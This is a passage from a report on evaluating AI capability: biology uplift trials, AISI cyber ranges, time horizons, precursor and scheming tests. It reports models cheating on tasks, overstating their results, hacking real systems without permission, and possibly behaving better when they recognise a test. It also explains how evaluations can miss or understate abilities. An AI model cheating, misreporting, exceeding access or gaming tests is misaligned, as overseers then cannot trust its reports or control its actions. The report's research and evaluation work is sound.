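where a and b are the numbers of successes in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. To get the 95% interval, one divides and multiplies the observed ratio by e^(1.96s). With 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76, that factor is about 3.6, so the observed ratio of 0.79 is compatible with anything from 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a more exact method and got 0.24 to 2.62. For cell culture, in which 53 and 42 people succeeded, the same formula gives a factor of only 1.3.

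The interval for the core tasks includes both a halving and a doubling of the success rate. Two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead.

Active Site had expected more participants to finish. Pilot work had suggested that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 250 people in each group.

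Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that lets difficulty vary by task and skill vary by person. The model assumes that AI has similar effects across tasks, so results from tasks with many successes help estimate the effect on tasks with few. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated gain is 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85% probability that the true effect is positive. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

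The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that the tasks are alike. Even so, it is the best single summary of the trial. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little, and a fivefold gain is very unlikely. This offers some reassurance if a framework requires stronger safeguards only after a dramatic gain, but not if it treats a doubling as serious, because the trial does not rule out a doubling.

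The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied a working laboratory, split the process into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But they also prevented participants from posting questions on forums, writing to anyone for help or studying at home, and they stopped the trial after eight weeks. Conditions that apply to both groups mostly change the success rates without changing the ratio between them, but some affect the ratio too. For example, a model is less useful to someone who can call an experienced friend, and more useful to someone who must also set up the laboratory.

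### The cloning task, recounted

Molecular cloning was the only task on which the model group did worse. This is surprising because participants must decide which pieces of DNA fit together, and by which method, before they start any lab work, and those decisions need only a computer. In the original coding, 60 people in the model group requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) made the correct product. This suggests that most people had a sound design but lacked the manual skill to carry it out.

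In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a different reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reviewed participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, and found that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, but had then used the wrong ones. They therefore recoded each person by what they used in their final attempt. Of the 60 people, 33 used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used the right method. Of these 29 people with a workable design, 12 (41%) succeeded.

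That 41% is an upper bound on how well the group could do the hands-on step, because nobody knows how the other 31 people would have fared with a correct design. If s is the share of them who would have succeeded, the rate for all 60 is

(12 + 31s) / 60.

This comes to 20% if none of the others would have managed it, and to 41% if they would have done as well as the 29. They would probably have done somewhat worse, since people who choose the right pieces are likely to be more careful or more able in other ways. The sample is also small, so the 12 in 29 result alone has a 95% interval of about 26% to 59%.

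Even so, the recount changes the explanation for the failures. At least 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed never had a design that could work, and the models contributed to this. Hong and colleagues had already reported that models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and that the model group placed its first requests sooner but got them right no more often than the internet group.

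Rodriguez and colleagues identified consequential mistakes in the 2025 conversations and found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of them. The newer models also handle poorly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. This improvement could matter a good deal for novices, who describe their problems differently from the experts who write benchmark questions.

If all 60 people had received a correct design and followed it, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the model group, would have completed the task. In the internet group 18% did, so the risk ratio would have been about 1.8 instead of slightly below 1. This rough estimate uses the most favourable value at every step and covers only one of the three tasks. Most people would still have failed at virus production, since only 18% of the model group succeeded at it. The recount is a good reason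 to expect more uplift from newer models, but measuring that uplift would require a new trial.

### Tacit knowledge or bad advice

The recount bears on an older argument about what keeps untrained people from doing dangerous biology. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and can't fully put into words, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate laboratory work relies on muscle memory and trained senses, which people acquire from mentors at the bench, and that assessments of AI risk leave these out. If that is the main barrier, a model can provide all the published information and still be of little use to a novice.

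Several findings from the Active Site trial fit this view. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show a technique rather than just describe it. Participants with models thought them less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. In the recount, 17 of the 29 people with a workable design still failed.

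Experienced scientists seem to face a similar limit. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports on a 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI heavily but found it less helpful in the laboratory. But these researchers already have hands-on skills, so the survey may only show that experiments take time regardless of who is advising.

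The results for individual tasks fit the tacit-knowledge theory less well. Active Site had expected novices to find cell culture difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group succeeded without one. Models appeared to help most with cell culture and gave no advantage in cloning, the first half of which can be solved at a desk. A simple version of the theory would predict that models help more with cloning than with cell culture.

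Participants may also have used the models poorly. Two in five never uploaded a photograph, although all had learned about the feature in training and it might have helped them diagnose a failing experiment. But people who used models more were no more successful at cell culture, so heavier use might not have changed the result.

These explanations can all be true together. The disagreement is about how much each contributes, which affects how quickly the barrier is likely to fall. Developers are already correcting wrong advice from one release to the next, so a barrier made of wrong advice can fall within months, even if the people using the models do not change. A barrier of manual skill would fall more slowly, through practice or through tools that demonstrate a technique as well as describe it. Hong and colleagues mention augmented reality as one possibility. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*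 (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI meaningfully lowers this barrier, and the trial does not settle it. The cloning results show that failure at the bench does not prove that tacit knowledge was the obstacle, because the experiment may have been designed in a way that could not work.

### Novices and experts

Some critics think that trials like Active Site's study the wrong people. An expert knows what to ask, recognises a bad answer and can carry out a good one, so experts should benefit from a better model before novices do. If a framework's threshold depends on novices succeeding, developers may learn of the danger only after trained people have been exploiting the same abilities for a long time. The best-known attackers were trained too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees work on its biological weapons, and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United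 States probably came from a senior biodefence researcher.

Novices could still account for more of the added risk, because there are far more of them. Suppose that one American in a million would commit mass murder with a pathogen if they could, and that the proportion is the same among biologists. A population of 300 million then contains 300 such people, while the country's roughly 200,000 biologists with doctorates contain, on average, 0.2. Now suppose that a model raises an expert's chance of success from 10% to 20%, and a novice's from 0.01% to 0.02%. The expected number of extra successes is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 from experts and 300 × 0.0001 = 0.03 from novices, so novices add more even though almost all of them would fail.

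The argument depends heavily on the invented rates, and the historical cases count against the assumption that experts and novices are equally likely to turn to violence. No feasible trial can detect a rise from 0.01% to 0.02%, so researchers have to give novices tasks that some of them can finish, and then assume that the gain on those tasks carries over to much harder ones.

The benefit of using a model may be easier to observe among attackers who already have training, because they succeed more often. OpenAI's 2024 study provides weak evidence that experts gain more than students, though neither group's gain was statistically significant. The laboratory trials at Los Alamos and Active Site recruited people without experience, so they provide no direct evidence about people with experience.

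Trials with experts are harder to run. People with at most two weeks of lab experience are fairly similar to one another, but experts can range from recent graduates to professors with 20 years in virology, so chance could easily put more of the strong ones in one group. A crossover design avoids much of this problem. Each expert does one task with a model and a matched task without one, and half start with the model. The researchers compare each person only with themselves, so differences in general ability cancel out.

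A crossover trial, in which each person does one task with the model and one without, can need far fewer people than a trial that splits them into two groups. If lasting differences between people account for three quarters of the variation in scores, and luck on the day for the rest, a crossover trial with 20 experts is as precise as a two-group trial with 160. However, people learn from the first task, and the researchers need pairs of equally difficult tasks. Such pairs are scarce in real research, where a project may take months and nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

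METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the Active Site trial, expects studies of expert teams working on novel threats to be substantially harder to design, and urges researchers to start piloting them now. Besides recruitment, it cites the difficulty of defining success when the work is new and the greater care that hazardous research requires.

### Results about last year's models

Even a well-run trial tests models that developers have replaced by the time the results are published. METR counted four frontier model launches during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. Participants received two of the new models as they came out, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the models they could use changed during the trial. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about eight months after the first session. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and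 Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial like this one. METR proposes running trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers can repeat on every model. With the same eight-month delay, the newest published result would cover models eight to 14 months old.

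To use a trial in this way, researchers need to know how benchmark scores relate to uplift. In Active Site's trial, models at the level of o3 gave novices a gain of perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 times, but one data point can't show how fast uplift rises with the score. If models stop making errors that had been ruining whole projects, a modest rise in scores could bring a large rise in what novices achieve, and the cloning recount suggests that this is possible. Repeating the trial with the same tasks and newer models would provide a second data point. The success rates of the 2025 internet group give the next team a realistic basis for choosing its sample size.

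Staff for the trial are harder to find than money, since four people had to work on it for more than a year. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR notes that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward, which is true if the aim is to measure what a person can do with everything available. But a trial comparing two models would have to divide its participants further, and with success rates near 6% it would have very little chance of detecting a difference between them.

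The comparison group will also need to change. Active Site blocked every AI tool for its internet group, so the trial measured how much leading models as a whole help compared with having no AI. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it adds for someone who can already use last year's models or download an open-weight one. Adding a third group with access to older models would measure this, but the trial would need to recruit more people. A framework needs both comparisons because small gains over the previous model can add up, as they did on the knowledge tests.

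Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies and examined the difficulty of applying a method built for stable treatments to a technology that keeps changing. A drug stays the same after its trial, so doctors can rely on the result for decades. An AI model, the skill of its users and the tools around it all change at the same time.

METR's schedule relies on developers being able to correct mistakes. If a trial shows that a model hosted on a company's own servers gives more help than expected, the company can tighten its filters, and METR argues that a few months at higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. METR adds that the safeguards must already exist by then, because building and testing them takes months. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so a trial that finds substantial uplift after the release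 comes too late for the developer to withhold them.

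## Tests of agents on long tasks

Agentic tests measure how much of a job a model can finish on its own. In the trials of people working with models, the person was often weaker than the model. An agent can take over much of the person's work, so its user may need little more than a goal and the money to run it.

An agentic test needs an environment to work in, tools, a goal, a budget of time or money, and a check of the end state, whereas a question test needs only questions and an answer key. To assess whether a model could do a bookkeeper's job, a question test might ask which of four entries records a refund. An agentic test would give the model a copy of a shop's accounts that are $312 out, a spreadsheet program and a two-hour limit, then check whether the corrected accounts balance. The model has to decide for itself which entries to inspect. It may use a method the evaluators didn't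 anticipate, and an early mistake can make its later work wrong unless it notices and goes back.

Designing this check is harder than writing an answer key. The model could make the accounts balance by inventing a $312 refund, and a program that checked only the totals would count this as a success. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, said in July that every model it tested had tried to cheat at least some of the time. Evaluators therefore have to review the agent's actions as well as the result.

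### Hacking challenges and cyber ranges

The simplest agentic tests in cybersecurity are capture-the-flag challenges. An agent must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", so success is easy to check. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

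Each challenge tests one skill, but a real intrusion requires dozens of steps across many computers. To test this, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later completed it in 6 of 10.

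In a long task, a small improvement in the reliability of each step can greatly increase how often an agent finishes. If every step had the same probability p of success, and one failure ended the attempt, the agent would finish all 32 steps with probability p³². It would finish 30% of the time if p were about 96.3%, and 60% of the time if p were about 98.4%. An evaluator who tested the steps one by one would see a gain of about two percentage points and might conclude that little had changed, even though the agent would complete twice as many attacks on the range.

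Real agents can retry a failed step, and the steps are not equally hard. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across its first ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. If the steps had been equally hard, the failed attempts would have averaged about 12, so the harder steps seem to come late in this range. Counting steps also shows evaluators how far a failed attempt got, which a pass-or-fail score does not.

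Failed attempts can mislead as much as successful ones. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computer systems that run industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it, but AISI notes that the model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

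The token budget also affects the result. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. Tests with a small budget can therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

### Time horizons

METR devised a way to put tasks of very different lengths on one scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model succeeds half the time. Evaluators time people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the curve is

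P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Take an invented model with a horizon of four hours and b equal to 1. It would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 33% of eight-hour tasks and 14% of tasks that take a person 24 hours.

A model with a four-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people four hours, so no one could rely on it for such tasks. The four hours refers to human working time, and the model itself may finish in ten minutes. For hacking tasks, AISI uses a stricter standard of 80% success, by which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

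The measure is most useful for showing a trend. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, using the same 80% standard. This agreement makes it less likely that the trend is specific to one set of tasks, although hacking and software engineering draw on many of the same skills.

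The level is much less certain than the trend. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If those six were a random sample of long hacking tasks, a model that solves only 61% of such tasks would still solve all six one time in 20. The perfect score is therefore consistent with a wide range of success rates, and it doesn't show where the model would start to fail.

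AISI got these results with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Keeping the limit makes old and new models comparable, so the published horizons are a decent guide to how fast hacking ability is growing. But AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what each model can do, so an attacker with a normal budget could do more today than the horizons indicate.

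### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range because its existing tests were close to saturation. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) gives the results. The new range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no weak route planted for models to find, so an agent has to discover a way in that the designers did not know about.

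The range includes many defences that a careful company would use. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists separate Windows domains for corporate, management and research use, single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated endpoint protection (software that watches each computer for malicious activity). AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login details. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research domain.

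| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. The quickest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Many headlines used this figure, but it describes one unusually good attempt.

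Twelve successes in a row show that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have a one in 20 chance of such a run. But all 12 attempts were on the same network, so they provide a sample of only one for estimating how many hardened networks the model could break into. AISI could learn more about this from one attempt on each of 12 different networks, though at five months per network this would be very slow.

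The success rate was also saturated the first time AISI used the range, since it separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models but not the newer models from each other. The newer models still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as its predecessor and cost about 60% less. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is less informative, because AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

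How the two models succeeded may matter more than how often. AISI reports that they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen agents do on its earlier ranges. Zero Energy is good evidence that the models can do more than recognise well-known weaknesses, which is arguably all that success on a range with a planted route showed. One criterion for OpenAI's Critical threshold is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. AISI judged that its results support OpenAI's decision to place both models at that threshold.

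### What the range leaves out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are evidence about whether a model can do the work (the first stage of the chain from score to harm), but not about whether an ordinary user could get it to (the second). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards on, and according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), only approved security users can get the more permissive version.

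Other problems with the setup made the range easier than AISI intended. A mistake gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than they should have had, so AISI describes the test as one of "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately. AISI also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well with its simulation software, and the computers lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.

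The network is small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that most companies accumulate. This could bias the result in either direction, because an agent has less to search through but also fewer careless employees and neglected machines to exploit. A large company that has patched most of its computers may be an easier target than a small one that has patched all of them.

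The most important thing missing from Zero Energy is a security team. The range has automated protection, but no person or AI system investigates alerts and removes intruders. If one did, the attacker's speed would matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a team has a 10% chance of finding and stopping an intruder in each hour. The intruder's chance of lasting t hours is then 0.9ᵗ. An attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median successful attack would survive about 1% of the time, one as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median about 20%, and one as long as the fastest attempt about 57%. Two models with the same perfect score on the range could therefore pose very different threats to a defended network. The calculation overstates the attacker's chances in one respect, because an agent that had to avoid detection would probably work more slowly.

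AISI nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the agent could improve performance, and Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The results are a floor on ability in the test environment, but not on success against a company with a security team, since the agents never faced one. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats the models' progress as a change in the risk for every organisation. It is sensible to take precautions on that basis, because organisations need time to improve their defences, but the range result alone cannot show how large the change is.

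### Evidence from real systems

AISI has also tested models on a copy of the cloud platform that it built for its own researchers. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers spent two weeks searching the copy for weaknesses. The copy had no real users or data, but it had the same defences and detection systems as the live platform. The engineers assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

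Several models found serious flaws that nobody at AISI had known about. One attack required five steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A single model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. Combining steps in this way resembles what AISI tests on its ranges, so the exercise is fairly strong evidence that the skill carries over to a system built for another purpose. However, the exercise covered only one organisation, and AISI's own engineers set up the test, checked the findings and, in one version, approved each action before the model took it.

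In the same exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced one correctly identified some of the aggressive behaviour as abnormal. An agent that succeeds on a range without responders may therefore go unnoticed in a company with basic monitoring but attract attention in one with better monitoring.

Asking models to read source code and report weaknesses was much less reliable. It produced the most reports of serious flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many were minor or impossible to exploit. The method was the easiest to set up, but it took the most human time because sorting the reports required so much skilled work. If AISI had scored models by the number of severe flaws they reported, it would have greatly overestimated their abilities.

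Other evidence came from agents that acted on real systems without permission. OpenAI's models compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI separately disclosed that its models, running with reduced safeguards, had reached the public internet during outside organisations' cyber evaluations, including one at AISI. According to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*, AISI also said that an AI research system of its own had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people". Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer.

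These incidents show that the capability transfers from artificial environments to real systems. The owners of the affected systems had not prepared them for a test, planted a weakness or switched off a protection for an evaluator. The incidents do not show that every skill transfers equally, though. In most of the summer's cases, Martin notes, the models got in by basic means, not by the kind of experimental research that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra carried out on Zero Energy. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face also detected and contained the agent, a stage that Zero Energy lacks.

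The incidents are weak evidence of how often criminals will use such agents. The evaluators supplied the model, reduced its safeguards, paid for the computing and set a demanding goal. A criminal would have to arrange all of this and then decide that the likely profit was worth the risk of arrest. The same evaluations would produce the same incidents whether ten criminal groups or 10,000 wanted to use the models.

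Tests of agents on long tasks are more informative about harm that no person intends, which depends on how often agents take harmful actions unasked in normal use. To estimate that rate, evaluators would need to publish the number of runs without incidents as well as the incidents themselves. Even then, a rate measured in tests that reduce safeguards and give the agent a hacking goal would probably overstate the rate for an agent that books flights or edits spreadsheets.

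The timing of actual attacks also shows that capability and use can be only loosely linked. Five months after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software patches. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in these attacks since September, but that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models.

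### From a finished task to a real effect

Cyber range tests end close to the harm, because an agent with administrative control of a real research network could immediately start copying its secrets. Agentic biology tests end much earlier. *ABC-Bench* gives agents multi-step design tasks at a computer, and a successful agent produces a design that somebody must still make work in a laboratory. In the Active Site trial, most people with a workable cloning design failed to make the product.

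Such tests are still useful because many other participants in that trial never had a workable design, and an agent might supply one. People would still have to do the manual work, so a high score on a design task is a reason to repeat the laboratory trial with agents, not evidence that the whole project has become easy.

In ordinary software work, a large gain in coding can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Developers did far more coding, but a release also requires people to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks.

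A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that coding takes up a share f of the work on each release, that it becomes 2.8 times as fast, and that nothing else changes. The number of releases is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − f + f/2.8).

This equals 1.3 when f is about 0.36. If coding is 36% of the work, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% would take as long as before. These figures don't reliably estimate how developers spend their time, because 180% is the top of the study's range and more coding activity is not quite the same as faster coding.

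The same reasoning applies to crime. A ransomware group has to choose victims, break in, negotiate and move the money, so an agent that makes breaking in nearly effortless will raise the number of completed crimes by less than a range score might suggest. The comparison has limits, because criminals don't need colleagues to approve each change, and they may lose little from a botched attack, whereas a company can lose customers over a botched release. Agents may also take over the other steps. For a catastrophe that requires only one successful attack, a modest rise in the number of attacks could matter more than it would for fraud.

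Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. This kind of work is harder to turn into a task with a clear end state. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' written reports overstated their results, much as the models AISI tested had exaggerated the flaws they found in source code.

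An agent on a cyber range gets clear feedback, because a login either works or fails. A researcher, however, has to choose an idea without knowing whether a good one can be found, and may discover that it was a poor choice only after an expensive experiment. A long time horizon on well-defined tasks therefore does not show that a model can replace researchers, which matters for the thresholds some frameworks set for automated AI research. For the same reason, evaluators should measure the result themselves instead of relying on the agent's report.

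Epoch AI's test is weaker evidence about newer models. Two later models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results reflect both memory and invention. The test also used a single method, as Zero Energy uses a single network. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every attempt on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, released later the same year, succeeded in every attempt it completed. A developer that relied on Sol's failure to decide how to protect Astra would have badly underestimated what Astra could do.

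## Studies of whether one test predicts another

Safeguards take months to build and test, so a developer that first notices a dangerous ability in a finished model must either delay the release or go ahead without protection. To give developers more time, frameworks include tests for precursors, which are easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. If a model fails the precursor test, the developer continues training and tests again later, and starts preparing safeguards once the model passes.

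According to Barnett and Thiergart, this practice assumes that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see precursors before the dangerous ability develops. Their companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), adds that the dangerous ability must require the precursor, and that the gap between the two must be long enough for a scheduled test to fall inside it.

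That gap can shrink while the thresholds stay the same. Suppose hacking becomes dangerous at a time horizon of eight hours and the early test responds at one hour, three doublings earlier. If the time horizon doubles every eight months, as AISI originally estimated, the gap is 24 months. At AISI's revised estimate of 4.7 months, it is about 14. A developer that tests every six months could detect the precursor up to six months late, leaving as little as 18 months to prepare at the slower pace and eight at the faster one. Barnett and Thiergart also describe a case with no gap, in which a better elicitation method reveals the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time.

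Evaluators could earn trust in their warnings through a record of correct predictions, but Barnett and Thiergart found no such record in 2024.

### Apollo Research's check of its own tests

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) provides a small amount of early evidence on whether one test predicts another. It compares precursor tests for scheming with later tests of scheming itself. A model schemes when it deceives or subverts its developers or users to pursue a goal that conflicts with theirs. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, built the precursor tests in May 2024 and based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4o on them. It released the tests of scheming itself in December 2024.

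The precursor tests covered a model's reasoning about itself and about what other people know. In one, the model had to write an email containing a certain word, but a filter scrambled that word in everything it wrote. The model had to notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. The easy version explained the filter and named the file to edit, while the hard version gave no hint. The scheming tests gave a model a goal, let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else, and recorded what it did. They also came in easy, medium and hard versions.

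Apollo ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models. To see whether the precursor tests could work as an alarm, it looked for a pair of thresholds such that no model below the precursor threshold scored above the scheming threshold. The pairs with few misses were often trivial, such as one that set the scheming threshold at 0.85. Precursor scores also explained little of the variation in scheming scores. Apollo rated the precursors' predictive power as low to medium, depending on the analysis, and clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions.

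The easy versions were somewhat useful predictors, while the hard versions were neutral or misleading. Apollo attributes this to hard precursors often depending on one unusual insight. Very capable models scored zero on the filter task because they never checked whether something was changing their output. A developer would have found that score reassuring. A test that nearly every model fails is also as uninformative as a saturated one.

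General capability may account for part of the mismatch. Precursor scores had a correlation of 0.82 with an index of general capability, and scheming scores only 0.41, so the index accounts for 67% of the variation in precursor scores and 17% in scheming scores (the squared correlations). Apollo notes that its scheming tests measure both what a model can do and what it tends to do, and a test of reasoning skill can't be expected to predict a model's tendencies well. Apollo recommends testing the ability of interest directly wherever possible.

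### What a small set of tests can establish

Even a small study can refute the claim that a precursor always comes first, because one clear miss is enough. Showing that an early test is reliable takes far more data. If a test caught all 22 models that had a dangerous ability, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate would still be about 13%, or one dangerous model in eight. The real limit would be higher, because models from the same developer resemble each other and do not count as 22 independent cases.

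Correlations from a few models are also unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of how safely agents behave. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. (A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.) Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The researchers also drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of these groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

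Apollo's result shows that sensible-looking precursors can fail. It provides little evidence about how often precursors for hacking or biology would fail, because those dangers depend less on a model's inclinations.

### Weak elicitation

The other premise, that a failed test means a missing ability, does not hold when evaluators don't bring out a model's best performance. Often the easiest way to improve performance is to let the model use more tokens. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent. Each tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

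The effect extends beyond hacking. AISI later varied the budget on seven benchmarks, and the news site The Decoder reports that success rates rose by up to 25 percent, with newer models benefiting most. Tracking progress with a fixed budget can therefore understate how much models have improved. In an invented example, an old model solves 40% of tasks on a small budget and 44% on a large one, while a new model solves 50% and 62%. The gap between the models is 10 percentage points on the small budget and 18 on the large one. A threshold that developers set using the old model would trigger too late for the new one.

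*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability describes only a test configuration if it omits how the ability was elicited. One developer, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits to matching its elicitation to the resources of the actors in each threat model. The review scores that commitment at 75% and raises the question of what resources the developer assumes those actors have. Without knowing this, an outsider can't tell whether a model failed a test because it lacks the ability or because the elicitation had too few resources.

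### Models that recognise a test

A model may also do worse, or behave better, because it recognises that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the person seemed to have a genuine need for the answer. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. They did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise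 a test.

A model could severely distort a test result by behaving differently when it believes it is being tested. For example, a model might misbehave only when it believes nobody is testing it. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real use for a test, it will misbehave in 10% of the situations that could provoke it during testing and 90% of those in real use, so the test would understate the problem ninefold.

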